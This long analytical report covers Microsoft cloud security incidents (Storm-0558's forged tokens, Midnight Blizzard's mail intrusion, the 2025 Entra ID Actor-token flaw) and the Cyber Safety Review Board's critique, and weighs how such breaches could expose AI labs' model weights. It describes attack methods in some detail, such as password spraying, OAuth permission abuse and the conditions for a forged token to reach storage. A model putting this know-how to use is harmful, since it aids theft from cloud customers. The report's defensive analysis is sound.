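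On 6 September 2023 Microsoft nevertheless announced that it had finished its technical investigation. It said the consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump, a snapshot of the program at the moment it failed. These snapshots should leave out keys, but a timing error had left the signing key in this one, and Microsoft's scans had missed it. Staff had then moved the snapshot from the isolated production network to a debugging area on the internet-connected corporate network. The engineer's compromised account had access to that area. Microsoft called this the "most probable" route, although it no longer had logs that would show the theft.

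Microsoft realised soon afterwards that the explanation was inaccurate, because it had not found any crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November 2023 but did not correct the public post until 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so. In the correction, Microsoft wrote that the timing error affected whether the snapshot could leave the secure system, not whether it contained the key. The original post had presented moving the snapshot as standard practice, but Microsoft now said only that its rules at the time had not prohibited it.

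Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, judged that the theory had gone from "most probable" to "theoretically possible". Microsoft kept a broader version as its leading hypothesis, in which operational errors let the key out of the signing system and the group found it through a compromised engineer's account. The public evidence makes this only plausible, because it shows that an intruder was on the right network in the right year but not that the key was there.

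No public explanation appears to have replaced this one. By mid-2026 Microsoft had not updated its post since the March 2024 correction, and the news site BTW Media still treated the group's route to the key as unknown. This matters to Microsoft's other customers because the company cannot be sure it has fixed a weakness it has not identified. The Board also did not settle whether the group had taken other keys.

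Microsoft revoked all the consumer keys that were valid at the time, issued new ones from better-protected systems, and also replaced enterprise signing keys. It then saw Storm-0558 go back to phishing, which is reasonable evidence that the group had no other working key in the summer of 2023. This is weaker evidence that the original route is closed, because if Microsoft's leading hypothesis is right, the group obtained the key in 2021 and Microsoft noticed no misuse of it for about two years.

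### Whether the key worked beyond email

Microsoft initially reported that the intrusion had affected only Outlook.com and Exchange Online. In July 2023 Wiz argued that the attackers could have used the same key to access many other applications. An application's risk depended on which accounts it accepted and which of Microsoft's lists of keys it used.

| Accounts that the application admits | Would it accept a token forged with the 2016 key? |
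|---|---|
| Personal accounts only | Yes |
| Personal accounts and those of any organisation | Yes for personal accounts; for organisational accounts, only if the application did not check the issuer properly |
| Accounts of any organisation, but no personal accounts | Only if the developer had set it to use the common list of keys |
| Accounts of one organisation | No |

Applications that used the older version 1.0 of Microsoft's system were safe too. Wiz said the exposed applications included Microsoft's SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams, as well as other companies' applications that let people log in with a Microsoft account. It estimated that millions of applications were potentially vulnerable. It also warned that an intruder could have used a forged token to create other means of access that would still work after Microsoft revoked the key.

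Microsoft told CRN (*Microsoft Cloud Breach*) that it had "not observed those outcomes in the wild". Wiz had described what the key could do, without claiming that Storm-0558 did it, so Microsoft's statement does not contradict its analysis. Wiz also thanked Microsoft for helping to make the analysis technically accurate. Microsoft (2023) released extra fixes to help customers validate tokens in their own applications, so it evidently saw some risk there. The Board later agreed that the key could have given access to other Microsoft and third-party applications.

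Microsoft's statement is fairly reliable for its own services. None of its systems ever signed enterprise tokens with a consumer key, so any token signed that way had to be a forgery, and Microsoft could search its logs for such tokens. The statement is less reliable for applications that customers built, which validate tokens on their own. Wiz found that most of these applications do not record which key signed a token, so an intruder could have used the key there without leaving evidence that either Microsoft or the customer could find.

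### What a forged token would need to reach model weights

The intruders read mail, and there is no public evidence that they reached or tried to reach an AI lab's weights. Neither Wiz nor the Board lists Azure's bulk storage service or its control plane among the systems that the 2016 key could have opened. For a similar attack to reach weights, the storage service would have to accept tokens signed with the stolen key, the tokens would have to carry the right permissions, and the network would have to allow the attacker's connection.

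A storage service that holds a company's files should reject a consumer key. It would have accepted the 2016 key only if its developers had made a mistake like the one in the mail system, and Microsoft has since added the missing check to its library. A stolen Entra ID key would be much more dangerous, because services for organisations are supposed to accept those keys, so the thief would not need a second flaw. Microsoft says the intrusion did not affect its enterprise keys. A lab can reduce its exposure by limiting its internal tools to accounts from its own organisation, since Wiz found that applications restricted in this way were safe from the consumer key. It has no such choice with the storage service, because Microsoft decides how that service validates tokens.

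Permissions were a minor obstacle in the mail intrusion. People can read their own mailboxes, so the group only had to forge a token in the owner's name. Far fewer people can read a lab's weights. Under the arrangement OpenAI described in 2024, a researcher needed approval from more than one person, and the permission later expired. If the storage service looks up permissions in its own records, an attacker has to find out who has access at that moment and forge a token for that person. If the service reads permissions from the token, the attacker can write in whichever ones are needed.

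Software accounts may be easier to exploit than researchers' accounts. The servers that run a model have to load its weights whenever they restart, so their accounts probably have permission to read the weights at all times. An attacker would still need to learn how the lab names and organises these accounts. Storm-0558 seems capable of that kind of research, since Microsoft describes the group as "keenly aware" of its targets' logging policies and authentication requirements.

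Network access is probably the largest difference between the two cases. Outlook Web Access accepts requests from anywhere on the internet, so Storm-0558 could use its forged tokens from rented servers. OpenAI's research storage had a private connection in 2024, and the company's network blocked outgoing traffic to unapproved addresses. To use a forged token on the storage service, an attacker would first have to get inside the lab's network or change its rules.

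All three conditions have to hold, so the chance of success is

P = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where A means that the service accepts the key, B that the token carries the right permissions, C that the network lets the attacker through, and the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the three chances are 10%, 50% and 10%. (These figures are invented.) The attack then succeeds 0.5% of the time. But if the lab's network administrators also log in through Entra ID, the attacker could forge their tokens too, which might raise the last figure from 10% to, say, 80%, and the total to 4%. The network rules would be the same in both cases, and the whole increase would come from using one identity system for both storage and network administration.

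This reasoning applies to the weights that OpenAI stores in its own part of Azure, not to the copies that Microsoft runs. Microsoft says that employees need dedicated accounts, secure workstations and hardware devices to reach its production systems, and that it limits what they can open and for how long. It is unclear whether a forged token could get round these measures. It probably could not if the production systems check the workstation and hardware device themselves, but it might if they rely on the identity system for those checks.

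A Microsoft signing key would not normally work at AWS or Google Cloud, but companies can let employees log in to one cloud with an account from another provider. If a lab's engineers used Microsoft Entra ID accounts to log in to AWS, a security failure at Microsoft could expose the model weights the lab kept at Amazon. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI or Anthropic does this.

Microsoft (2026) reported in May that another group, Storm-2949, had turned a compromised identity into a cloud-wide breach without a signing key. A stolen account initially gives an attacker only its owner's access, whereas a signing key lets the attacker pose as any user whose tokens it can sign.

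If an attacker got in, the provider might have very little time to respond. At one gigabit per second, the two-terabyte weights file in the earlier example would take about four and a half hours to copy. In 2023 Microsoft took eleven days from the first report to block the key in enterprise mail, if its own dates are right. That delay harmed the State Department, but blocking the key still kept the intruders from reading later messages. A lab would gain much less from revoking the key on the eleventh day, because the thief would already have the whole model.

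## The provider's corporate network: the Midnight Blizzard intrusion

A cloud provider's employees write email, answer support requests and negotiate contracts on a corporate network, which the provider keeps separate from the production systems that run the cloud. In late November 2023, about five months after Microsoft blocked the signing key that Storm-0558 had stolen, a different group, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, broke into Microsoft's corporate network. The US and British governments identify the group as part of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to Rappler, the Russian government had never responded to that accusation as of June 2024. SecurityWeek says the group is also blamed for the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a maker of IT management software.

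Midnight Blizzard did not need forged tokens for this intrusion. It guessed a password and then used permissions that Microsoft itself had granted.

### From an old test account to executives' mail

The group began with a password spray, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. Microsoft (2024) explained that the group chose a limited number of accounts and made few attempts so that Microsoft would not block it for failed logins. The group also sent its traffic through home internet connections that ordinary people were using. The addresses changed so often that defenders could not rely on a list of suspicious ones.

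One of the guesses worked, on an account in an old test tenant that did not require a second proof of identity. The rest of the intrusion depended on OAuth, a standard that lets an application use data in another system with permissions that somebody has granted to it. Microsoft describes these steps:

1. From the test account, the group found and took over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment.
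2. It created more OAuth applications of its own, and a new user account to approve them in the corporate environment.
3. It used the test application to give its own applications a role called "full_access_as_app", which allows access to mailboxes.
4. Its applications logged in to Exchange Online and collected email from there.

An application with this role can open a mailbox without logging in as its owner, so strong passwords and two-factor authentication on the executives' accounts would not have stopped it. Creating several applications also made the group harder to remove. Microsoft warns that intruders can keep their access through such applications after losing the account they started with.

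Midnight Blizzard entered what Microsoft called a very small percentage of its corporate email accounts, belonging to senior leaders and to employees in cybersecurity, legal and other departments. At first, the group was looking for information about itself.

Microsoft's security team detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks after it began. The team found it in the logs of Exchange Web Services, which programs use to read mail, and recognised the group's habits. Microsoft did better here than in the Storm-0558 case, which it learned of from a customer. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2024), a notice to investors filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, says that the company removed the group's access to the mail accounts on or about 13 January.

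Microsoft said that no vulnerability in its products or services had caused the attack. This is fair in that the software did what its settings allowed, but Microsoft had chosen those settings, and its customers could not see or correct them. Microsoft added that its current policies would require a second factor on any such tenant set up today, but it had not applied them to the old one. The consumer signing system in the Storm-0558 case was also old, and Microsoft had not brought it up to its newer standards. The two intrusions suggest that Microsoft's written policies are a poor guide to how well it protects its older systems.

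### How Microsoft's account changed

Microsoft (2024) disclosed the intrusion on 19 January, a week after detecting it. At that point, it had no evidence that the group had reached customers' environments, production systems, source code or AI systems.

On 8 March, eight weeks after closing its mailboxes to the group, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had used information from the stolen mail to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems. A spokesman would not describe the source code, according to Fortune (2024). The group had also increased some of its activity, such as password sprays, by as much as ten times between January and February. In its *Form 8-K/A* (2024), an amended notice to investors filed the same day as the report, Microsoft described the attack as ongoing and warned that "further unauthorized access may occur".

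The January statement may have been accurate when Microsoft made it, since the March post refers to evidence from "recent weeks". But the finding was preliminary, and less than two months later one part of it no longer held.

Microsoft's reassurance in March was also narrower than the one in January. It said it had found no evidence that "Microsoft-hosted customer-facing systems" had been compromised, and did not mention AI systems. The omission is not evidence that the group reached any. The March statement would naturally cover the Azure service through which businesses use OpenAI's models, but less clearly any copies of those models that Microsoft's own developers might use internally. If it doesn't cover them, the only assurance about those copies in the two posts is January's, which Microsoft gave before it found that the group had accessed source code.

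### Passwords and keys in customers' mail

The stolen mail put customers at risk because some had exchanged secrets with Microsoft by email. Fortune reported that these included passwords, certificates and authentication keys. Microsoft said in March that the group was trying to use the secrets it had found, and that the company was contacting affected customers as it discovered them.

Suppose an engineer at an AI lab cannot connect a program to the lab's cloud storage. She emails the program's settings, which include a storage key, to the provider's support staff, and the message stays in a mailbox. An intruder who reads it a year later can still use the key if nobody has replaced it. With some storage keys, anyone who has the key can get in without logging in as a named user or providing a second factor.

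The key in this example is genuine, so the storage service would have no reason to reject it. Comparison with Microsoft's records exposed Storm-0558's forged tokens, but it would not expose a stolen key. The lab or the provider would have to notice someone using the key from an unusual place or for an unusual purpose.

The provider has to protect its mail, but the customer decides whether to email a key and how soon to replace it. In its public alert on the intrusion, CISA (2024) advised all organisations to prohibit staff from sharing unprotected sensitive information through insecure channels.

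### Emergency Directive 24-02

On 2 April 2024 CISA sent US federal civilian agencies an emergency directive, which they must by law obey. It published the directive on 11 April. CISA explained that it had at first sent the directive only to agencies because few organisations could act on it without Microsoft telling them which of their credentials were exposed.

CISA's *ED 24-02* calls the theft of agencies' correspondence with Microsoft a "grave and unacceptable risk". An agency had to act immediately if it knew or suspected that the group had one of its passwords, tokens or API keys (secrets that programs use to log in). By 30 April it also had to reset credentials in the associated applications, deactivate any of those applications it no longer used, and search its records of logins and issued tokens for malicious activity.

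The directive also covered agencies even if Microsoft had found no secrets in their stolen mail. They had until 30 April to establish everything their correspondence with the compromised Microsoft accounts contained and analyse how its loss affected their security. CISA evidently did not want to rely only on Microsoft's search for passwords, and an attacker could use the mail in other ways.

The agencies still needed Microsoft's help to learn what the group had taken. Microsoft told CISA that it would give agencies metadata about their stolen emails if those emails contained authentication secrets. It also agreed to supply metadata for all the stolen federal correspondence if a federal task force on cyber investigations asked for it.

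CISA had no such arrangement for private companies. In a public alert, it said that other organisations might also be affected and encouraged them to contact their Microsoft account team. The directive gave OpenAI no rights, though OpenAI would have had more influence over Microsoft than most customers, and its contract may have entitled it to more information.

CISA closed the directive and nine others on 8 January 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *CISA Closes 10 Emergency Directives as Vulnerability Catalog Takes Over*). According to HSToday, CISA had decided that the directive had achieved its objectives and that changes in practice had made it obsolete. That judgement was about federal agencies, so it is weak evidence of whether private customers replaced their exposed secrets.

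### Which customers were affected

The clearest public case is the US Department of Veterans Affairs. *Microsoft midnight blizzard hack targets*, a news report that draws on Bloomberg, says the group used a single set of stolen credentials to enter one of the department's test environments in Microsoft's cloud. The group stayed for one second, presumably to test the credentials, which the department has since changed.

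The department says this access occurred in or around January 2024, and Government Technology reports that Microsoft alerted it in March, perhaps two months after the group used the credentials. The delay did little harm to a test environment, but such a late warning would be of little use to a lab if a thief had already copied its model weights.

This case also helps to explain Microsoft's assurance about its customer-facing systems. When journalists asked about the department, Microsoft did not respond directly and repeated that it had no evidence that the systems it hosted for customers had been compromised. That statement is consistent with the department's case if Microsoft means that the group did not break into the cloud service itself, because an intruder with a valid password can enter a customer's account without doing so. The assurance is therefore some evidence against a break-in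 to Azure as a whole, but much weaker evidence that no customer's account was entered.

Two other federal bodies acknowledged that Microsoft had notified them. The Peace Corps said it had mitigated the vulnerability. The US Agency for Global Media, which oversees broadcasters such as Voice of America, learned that some of its data might have been stolen, but did not believe this included security data or sensitive personal information. Fortune (2024) also cites a Bloomberg report that the intrusion had exposed more than a dozen Texas state agencies and public universities.

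Much less is known about private customers. In late June 2024, more than five months after Microsoft detected the intrusion, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Tells Some Clients That Russian Hackers Viewed Emails* (2024) reported that more of them were learning that the group had their emails. Each could name an employee to read the stolen emails in a system Microsoft had built for this, according to Computing's *Microsoft notifies more customers their emails were accessed by Russian hackers*. Microsoft had already warned some of these customers and was now giving them more detail, while others were hearing of it for the first time. Neowin's *Microsoft reveals even more emails to customers were accessed by Russia-based hackers* adds that Microsoft did not name the customers or say how many there were.

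Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a cloud-computing company, disclosed in January 2024 that the same Russian agency had hacked it. Microsoft found that Midnight Blizzard was also targeting other organisations, so the hackers may have got into Hewlett Packard Enterprise without using Microsoft's mail.

Microsoft's posts and filings on the intrusion name no AI lab as affected, and neither does CISA's directive. The customers identified in the press reports above are public bodies. This is only weak evidence that the labs were unaffected, because Microsoft published no list of affected customers and a private company that received a notice could have kept quiet about it. OpenAI was more exposed than Anthropic, because Anthropic did not yet use Azure. Microsoft's executives and lawyers probably had emails about OpenAI, but it is not publicly known whether Midnight Blizzard took any.

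### What a provider's offices hold about a lab

A lab that rents a large cluster has to tell the provider a lot about it. Support tickets may include error messages, machine and account names, and sometimes a key. Engineers who plan a cluster together exchange descriptions of its networks and storage. Contract correspondence may reveal which security measures the lab has asked for, which sites it will use and who is in charge of them. None of the public accounts shows that Midnight Blizzard took such records about a lab, but a provider's staff need them for their work and probably keep them on the corporate network.

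These records would not contain the model weights, but they could help an attacker overcome the obstacles to using a forged or stolen credential. A support ticket might name an account that can read the weights, and a planning document might describe the private network around the storage. An attacker could also write a convincing email that quotes a real ticket and appears to come from the provider's engineer, to trick a lab employee into giving up a password.

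A leaked storage key would be more directly useful to an attacker, but the private connection and network rules that OpenAI described in 2024 might still have stopped the attacker from using it.

Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard exploits the trust between service providers and their customers to reach the customers. The group usually targets governments, diplomats, non-governmental organisations and IT service providers, and Microsoft says its objectives rarely change. The evidence that the group has the skills to attack a lab through its provider is therefore stronger than the evidence that it wants model weights.

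The stolen information may remain useful for years. A customer can replace an exposed key in minutes, but if the attackers have a description of how its cluster is built, the customer would have to rebuild part of the cluster to make that description out of date. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft warned that the group could still use the stolen information to try to enter the company's systems. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence of new activity. But Microsoft also stated as fact that attacks on its infrastructure, such as this intrusion, "have also affected our customers".

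## The Cyber Safety Review Board's critique and what Microsoft changed

In August 2023 the Secretary of Homeland Security announced that the Cyber Safety Review Board would examine the Storm-0558 intrusion and, more broadly, how cloud providers verify identity. The Board looked for causes in how Microsoft works, and these matter to every customer, including AI labs. In spring 2024 it concluded that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul".

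### The Board's members and powers

President Biden created the Board by executive order in 2021. The Washington Times (2024) reported that it had 15 members, including senior federal officials and executives from Google and the security company Palo Alto Networks. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), an FAQ page, explains that only the President, the Secretary of Homeland Security or the director of CISA could assign the Board an incident. The Board had no regulatory powers and could not issue subpoenas, so it relied on companies to cooperate.

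Microsoft cooperated through briefings and written answers. The 20 organisations that gave evidence also included its competitors AWS, Google, Oracle and IBM, security companies such as Wiz and CrowdStrike, two of the victims (the State and Commerce Departments), and the British and Canadian cyber security agencies. No AI lab or specialist AI cloud took part. The Board attributed many of its facts to a named company or agency but marked the sources of many others only as "Anonymized", so outsiders cannot check where those came from.

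Board members from industry might have had an interest in criticising Microsoft. The Board's chair, Robert Silvers, told Lawfare that government ethics lawyers check every member's finances before a review. His deputy, Heather Adkins, heads security engineering at Google and recused herself because Google competes with Microsoft. A few other members also recused themselves. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike who by then ran a policy organisation, replaced Adkins as deputy chair. Twelve members completed the review. Eight were federal officials, and none of the twelve worked for a large competitor of Azure. The federal members had a different interest, because the intruders had read their own government's email.

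*Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (Hamin and Han, 2024) pointed out other weaknesses in the Board's design. Board members served part-time and kept their usual jobs, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, has full-time commissioners. The paper also called for Congress to require other government agencies to respond to the Board's recommendations.

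The Board lost its members before Congress got far with such plans. On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security removed all members of the department's advisory committees. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* notes that the Board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked campaign against at least nine telecommunications companies. The order also removed the members of the department's AI Safety and Security Board, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). Dismissed members could reapply, but in March the department gave notice that it was terminating its discretionary advisory committees, as the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025) records. The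 Board can therefore no longer check what Microsoft has changed.

### Seven grounds for the verdict

The Board gave seven reasons for calling Microsoft's security culture inadequate:

1. Microsoft made a series of avoidable errors without which the intrusion would have failed.
2. It did not notice the loss of its signing key and learned of the problem from a customer.
3. Other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.
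4. In 2021 it let a laptop from a newly acquired company onto its corporate network without detecting that hackers had compromised it.
5. It knew for months that its public explanation of the key's theft was wrong before it corrected it.
6. Midnight Blizzard later got into its executives' mail, source code and internal systems.
7. So many governments and essential services depend on Microsoft that it has to meet the highest standards.

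The Board's finding that Microsoft made avoidable errors is well supported, because the Board could work out what would have happened without them. The 2016 key would not have worked in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its consumer keys by hand, finished automating the process, or set up an alert for old keys. If Microsoft's mail service had checked which kind of key had signed each token, the key would not have given access to any government department's or company's mail.

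Microsoft's decision to stop replacing consumer keys is the best evidence about its culture. The missing check was an oversight, but Microsoft deliberately stopped replacing the keys after an outage, and two years later it still had not introduced an automatic system. It evidently gave more weight to keeping the service running than to the risk from old keys.

Early in the review, Microsoft told the Board that the errors in the uncorrected blog post were "not material". The Board objected that customers had relied on the post to judge their own risk. A customer who believes its provider has found and fixed the flaw may see no reason to move sensitive data or add its own protections.

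Two of the Board's seven grounds give less support to its criticism of Microsoft than the others. One is the Midnight Blizzard intrusion, which the Board did not investigate and knew about only from Microsoft's own disclosures. The other is the importance of Microsoft's products, which is a reason to expect more of the company but not evidence that it performed badly.

The Board accepted that any one of the failings "might be understandable" but based its verdict on all of them together. Microsoft's defenders could reply that investigators would find a similar list of failings at any company of its size if they looked as closely. Only the Board's comparison with other providers tests whether Microsoft was worse than its peers.

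### What other providers did differently

In 2009 Chinese hackers broke into Google and dozens of other companies in a campaign called Operation Aurora. The group believed to be responsible looked for the source code of login systems, the engineers who wrote it, and the places where companies kept their keys. Google later linked that group to at least one entity tied to Storm-0558. The Board found that other cloud providers had redesigned their identity systems to defend against this kind of attacker, and that Microsoft had not done enough to modernise its older systems.

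Google relies as much as possible on "stateful" tokens. Its identity system gives each token a unique identifier and records it in a database. A service that receives a token can look up the identifier, and will reject a forged token because the database has no record of it. Microsoft discovered the forgery in June 2023 by doing a similar check by hand, but by then the group had been reading mail for weeks. The Board notes that Google's method does not work for other companies' services that rely on a cloud provider's login system.

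Google also replaces its signing keys automatically where it can. The Board suggests doing this about once a month, which would have made the 2016 key useless long before 2023. Monthly replacement does much less against a thief who acts quickly. A key stolen at a random point in a 30-day cycle would work for another 15 days on average, and the two-terabyte weights file in the earlier example takes only about four and a half hours to copy.

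AWS gives each user or role its own secret key and has the customer's software sign every request separately. The software never sends the secret. It uses it to compute a temporary signing key, which in simplified form is

k = H(H(H(secret, date), region), service)

where H is a function that combines two inputs and that nobody can practically reverse. The software then uses k to sign one particular request, such as an instruction to read a certain file. Someone who intercepts the signed request could at most repeat it, and could not turn it into a different one. Someone who stole k could sign new requests, but only for one date, one region and one service.

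With this design, Storm-0558 could not have used a single stolen key to pose as users at 22 organisations. An attacker with a signing key for the right region's storage service could still copy a lab's weights. AWS also needs its own secret material to check each customer's signatures, so the design protects a lab only as well as AWS protects that material.

Oracle requires each customer to have its own pair of private and public keys for signing requests, so a thief with one customer's private key cannot reach another customer's data. This would have greatly reduced the number of victims in 2023, but it would not by itself help a lab that was the thief's only target. The lab gains more from being the only holder of its private key, because an intruder at the provider would then find only the public key.

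Some providers also hide proprietary data in their tokens. A forger who does not know about the data will leave it out, so the provider can detect the forgery. The Board recommends this as an extra warning rather than a main defence, since a skilled attacker might find the hidden data and copy it.

The Board based its descriptions of these controls on meetings with Google, AWS and Oracle. In investigating the failure at Microsoft, it could check the company's account against those of victims and government agencies, but it had no similar check on what the other three companies said about themselves. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the controls were practical and that Microsoft could have adopted them, but weaker evidence of how consistently the other companies applied them.

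### Microsoft's reforms, by its own count

Only some of the Board's 25 recommendations were specific to Microsoft. The Board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a security reform plan with dates, and to consider holding back new features until security had improved substantially. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, acknowledged the report in a blog post and promised to put security first, according to *Cyber Safety Review Board*, an online encyclopedia entry. Microsoft also testified before Congress in June 2024.

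Microsoft's main response was the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme it had announced in November 2023, before the Board reported. Microsoft published progress reports in September 2024, April 2025, November 2025 and July 2026, all with self-reported figures.

Microsoft first changed how it handles signing keys. By September 2024 it was creating, storing and automatically replacing the keys for both its consumer and enterprise systems in hardware security modules, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. These devices sign data internally and are built not to release the key. This is a sensible response from a company that does not know how it lost a key, because it prevents many of the ways a key could leak. A key that never leaves the device cannot turn up in a crash dump or a debugging area. An intruder might still manipulate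 the system around the device into signing a false token.

Microsoft took longer to fix the missing validation check. Computer Weekly reported that in September 2024 Microsoft's standard software for validating tokens covered more than 73% of the tokens that Entra ID issued for Microsoft's own applications. Developers might still have been using their own methods to validate the rest, as the mail team had in effect done.

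Microsoft's April 2025 report, *Securing our future* (2025), put the effort so far at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. It said Microsoft had moved the consumer signing service to virtual machines with confidential computing. Of the programme's 28 objectives, five were near completion and 11 had made significant progress. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) put the staffing at the equivalent of 35,000 engineers. These numbers show that Microsoft put in a lot of work, but they don't measure how much security improved.

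Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) listed three objectives as having reached their target, three as nearing completion and 12 as having made significant progress. If there were still 28 objectives, the other ten had made less progress. Six were finished or nearly finished, compared with five nearly finished fifteen months earlier. Microsoft last rated the protection of signing keys in November 2025, two and a half years after the intrusion, and described that objective as having made significant progress.

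The July 2026 figures also cover the weaknesses that Midnight Blizzard used to get in. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) states that phishing-resistant login methods protected 99.97% of user-device pairs at the company, and that Microsoft had removed 1.4 million unused applications.

Such percentages are hard to interpret without the totals. If Microsoft had 500,000 pairs of users and devices (an invented figure), the remaining 0.03% would be 150 pairs, and Midnight Blizzard needed only one account. It also matters whether Microsoft counts every old test tenant, because a tenant that nobody remembers is likely to be missing from both the total and the protected share. In the same post, Microsoft advises customers to inventory every tenant.

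The Board's main concern was culture, which is the hardest thing to measure. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) reported that 95% of employees had completed one course and that engineers' attitudes had improved by nine points. In July 2026 Microsoft reported that more than 99% of full-time employees had completed a different course, its mandatory Trust Code training. The completion figures show that staff took the courses. None of the figures measure whether managers now accept an outage or a late product to fix a security problem, which would be a better test.

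Outside observers have been sceptical of Microsoft's publicity but fairly positive about its effort, though none of the three cited here could audit the work. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected the company's claim that this was the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history, because Microsoft had not halted development of its core software as it did for a security drive 22 years earlier. The article still said that Microsoft seemed sincere. Practical 365, a site for administrators of Microsoft's products, was satisfied that the company had invested a great deal of time and money. Rob Joyce, who sat on the Board for the National Security Agency, credited Microsoft with "significant effort" to replace outdated systems (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*).

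### The Entra ID flaw of 2025

In July 2025, twenty months into the initiative, the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a way to take over almost any organisation's Entra ID tenant. Microsoft's services used undocumented "Actor tokens" to act on behalf of users when communicating with one another. An older interface for managing Entra ID accepted these tokens across tenants, so Mollema could request one in his own test tenant and use it to pose as a user in somebody else's. The Stack reported that the tokens were not subject to conditional access, the rules a customer sets for who may log in, from where and with what proof.

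Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* explained that an attacker could have done anything a tenant's most powerful administrators can do, including creating accounts, giving them any permission, and then using them to get into Microsoft 365 and Azure. The official entry for the flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

This flaw threatened model weights more directly than the 2016 key, which nobody has shown to work on Azure storage. An attacker could have created an account in a lab's tenant and given it permission to read the weights. Entra ID would then have issued that account genuine tokens, which the storage service would have accepted. Private network connections might still have stopped the attacker, unless the new account also had permission to change them. If OpenAI still relied on Entra ID, as it did in 2024, its tenant was probably exposed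 too. Anthropic did not announce Azure as a provider until November 2025, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July and Microsoft fixed it by 17 July, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. In 2023 Microsoft had needed eleven days to block the stolen key in enterprise mail, but it first had to work out what the intruders were doing, whereas Mollema told it what was wrong. Microsoft also listed the flaw publicly in September, although customers had nothing to install. The Board had asked cloud providers to do this because many did not disclose flaws that they could fix on their own servers.

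ITPro's *A terrifying Microsoft flaw could’ve allowed hackers to compromise ‘every Entra ID’* found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but SecurityWeek reported that an attacker could have used it without leaving a trace. SecurityWeek added that the attack might not have worked on national clouds, the separate versions of Azure that Microsoft runs for some governments.

The reforms had not caught the problem. Microsoft had spent much of its effort on signing keys, but Mollema did not need a stolen key because Microsoft's own system issued him the token. The weak point was an old component, as were the consumer signing system in the Storm-0558 case and the forgotten test tenant in the Midnight Blizzard case. An outsider found it, as the State Department had found the Storm-0558 intrusion, but this time before any known harm.

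The July 2025 attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, are sometimes added to this list. Windows Report's *Microsoft Patches A Critical Entra ID Vulnerability Discovered by Dutch Hacker* mentions them alongside the Entra ID vulnerability. The attackers targeted SharePoint servers that customers ran themselves. The attacks are some evidence about the quality of Microsoft's code, but they reveal little about how well Microsoft operates machines, installs updates and watches for intruders in Azure, because customers did that work on the targeted servers.

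### Azure and identity incidents in 2026

In 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Entra Connect Health, an identity service that lets administrators monitor the systems that manage their organisation's accounts. Microsoft introduced the flaw on 23 July, discovered it 109 days later, on 9 November, and fixed it on 19 November, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers exploited Microsoft Entra Connect Health flaw to access tenant data* (2026). The attackers could read the email addresses of technical contacts and details of how a tenant was set up. Microsoft said that they did not obtain passwords, tokens, working keys or information about Azure subscriptions, and that it found no unauthorised changes.

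Infobae's *Microsoft admitió que atacantes accedieron a correos de administradores de empresas* (2026) adds that the exposed data included an expired certificate for an internal Microsoft system retired in late 2024. Microsoft had kept the certificate, and the service still returned it. Microsoft did not reveal who the attackers were, when they began or how many organisations they reached.

A thief could not use the data to get into a lab's storage, but could use it to send the lab's administrators a convincing false warning about their own tenant. The incident matters more as a test of Microsoft's reforms. Old systems could explain the earlier failures, but Microsoft introduced this flaw in the same month it published its fourth progress report. Its new safeguards for writing software did not prevent the flaw, and its new monitoring took more than three months to find it. The limited damage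 is in Microsoft's favour, though it could mean either that Microsoft had separated the service well from more sensitive systems or that the service never had access to them.

Other attacks on Azure customers that year began with stolen credentials or deceived employees, so they are weak evidence against Microsoft's security. In September a group called Storm-3168 used two software accounts to explore a victim's cloud, collect storage keys and delete most of the storage accounts it targeted, making more than 100 deletion attempts in about seven minutes. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* reports that the secret for one of the software accounts had appeared on a public GitHub page, although Microsoft could not confirm that the attackers got it there. In October IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered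 Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) described another group, Storm-0940, that used credentials from a ConnectWise backup product to try to enter its customers' systems.

The Storm-2949 breach, which Microsoft described in May, also began with deceived employees, but it shows that network rules may help little once an attacker has a powerful account. @IT's *攻撃者はEntra IDから本番Azureへどう到達した？* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how the group posed as IT staff and persuaded users to approve a password reset. The group then used those accounts' permissions to change an Azure database's firewall rules so that it could connect, copied the data and removed the new rules to hide what it had done. It also downloaded large amounts of data from Azure storage.

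### From mail to AI hosting

The Board's evidence is most useful for judging Microsoft's identity systems. Employees use Entra ID to sign in to their email, engineers use it to sign in to Azure, and the 2025 flaw confirms that a failure in Entra ID could have spread to Azure. A lab that uses Entra ID to protect its model weights has good reason to treat the Board's findings as relevant, although Microsoft says it has since corrected the specific weaknesses that Storm-0558 used.

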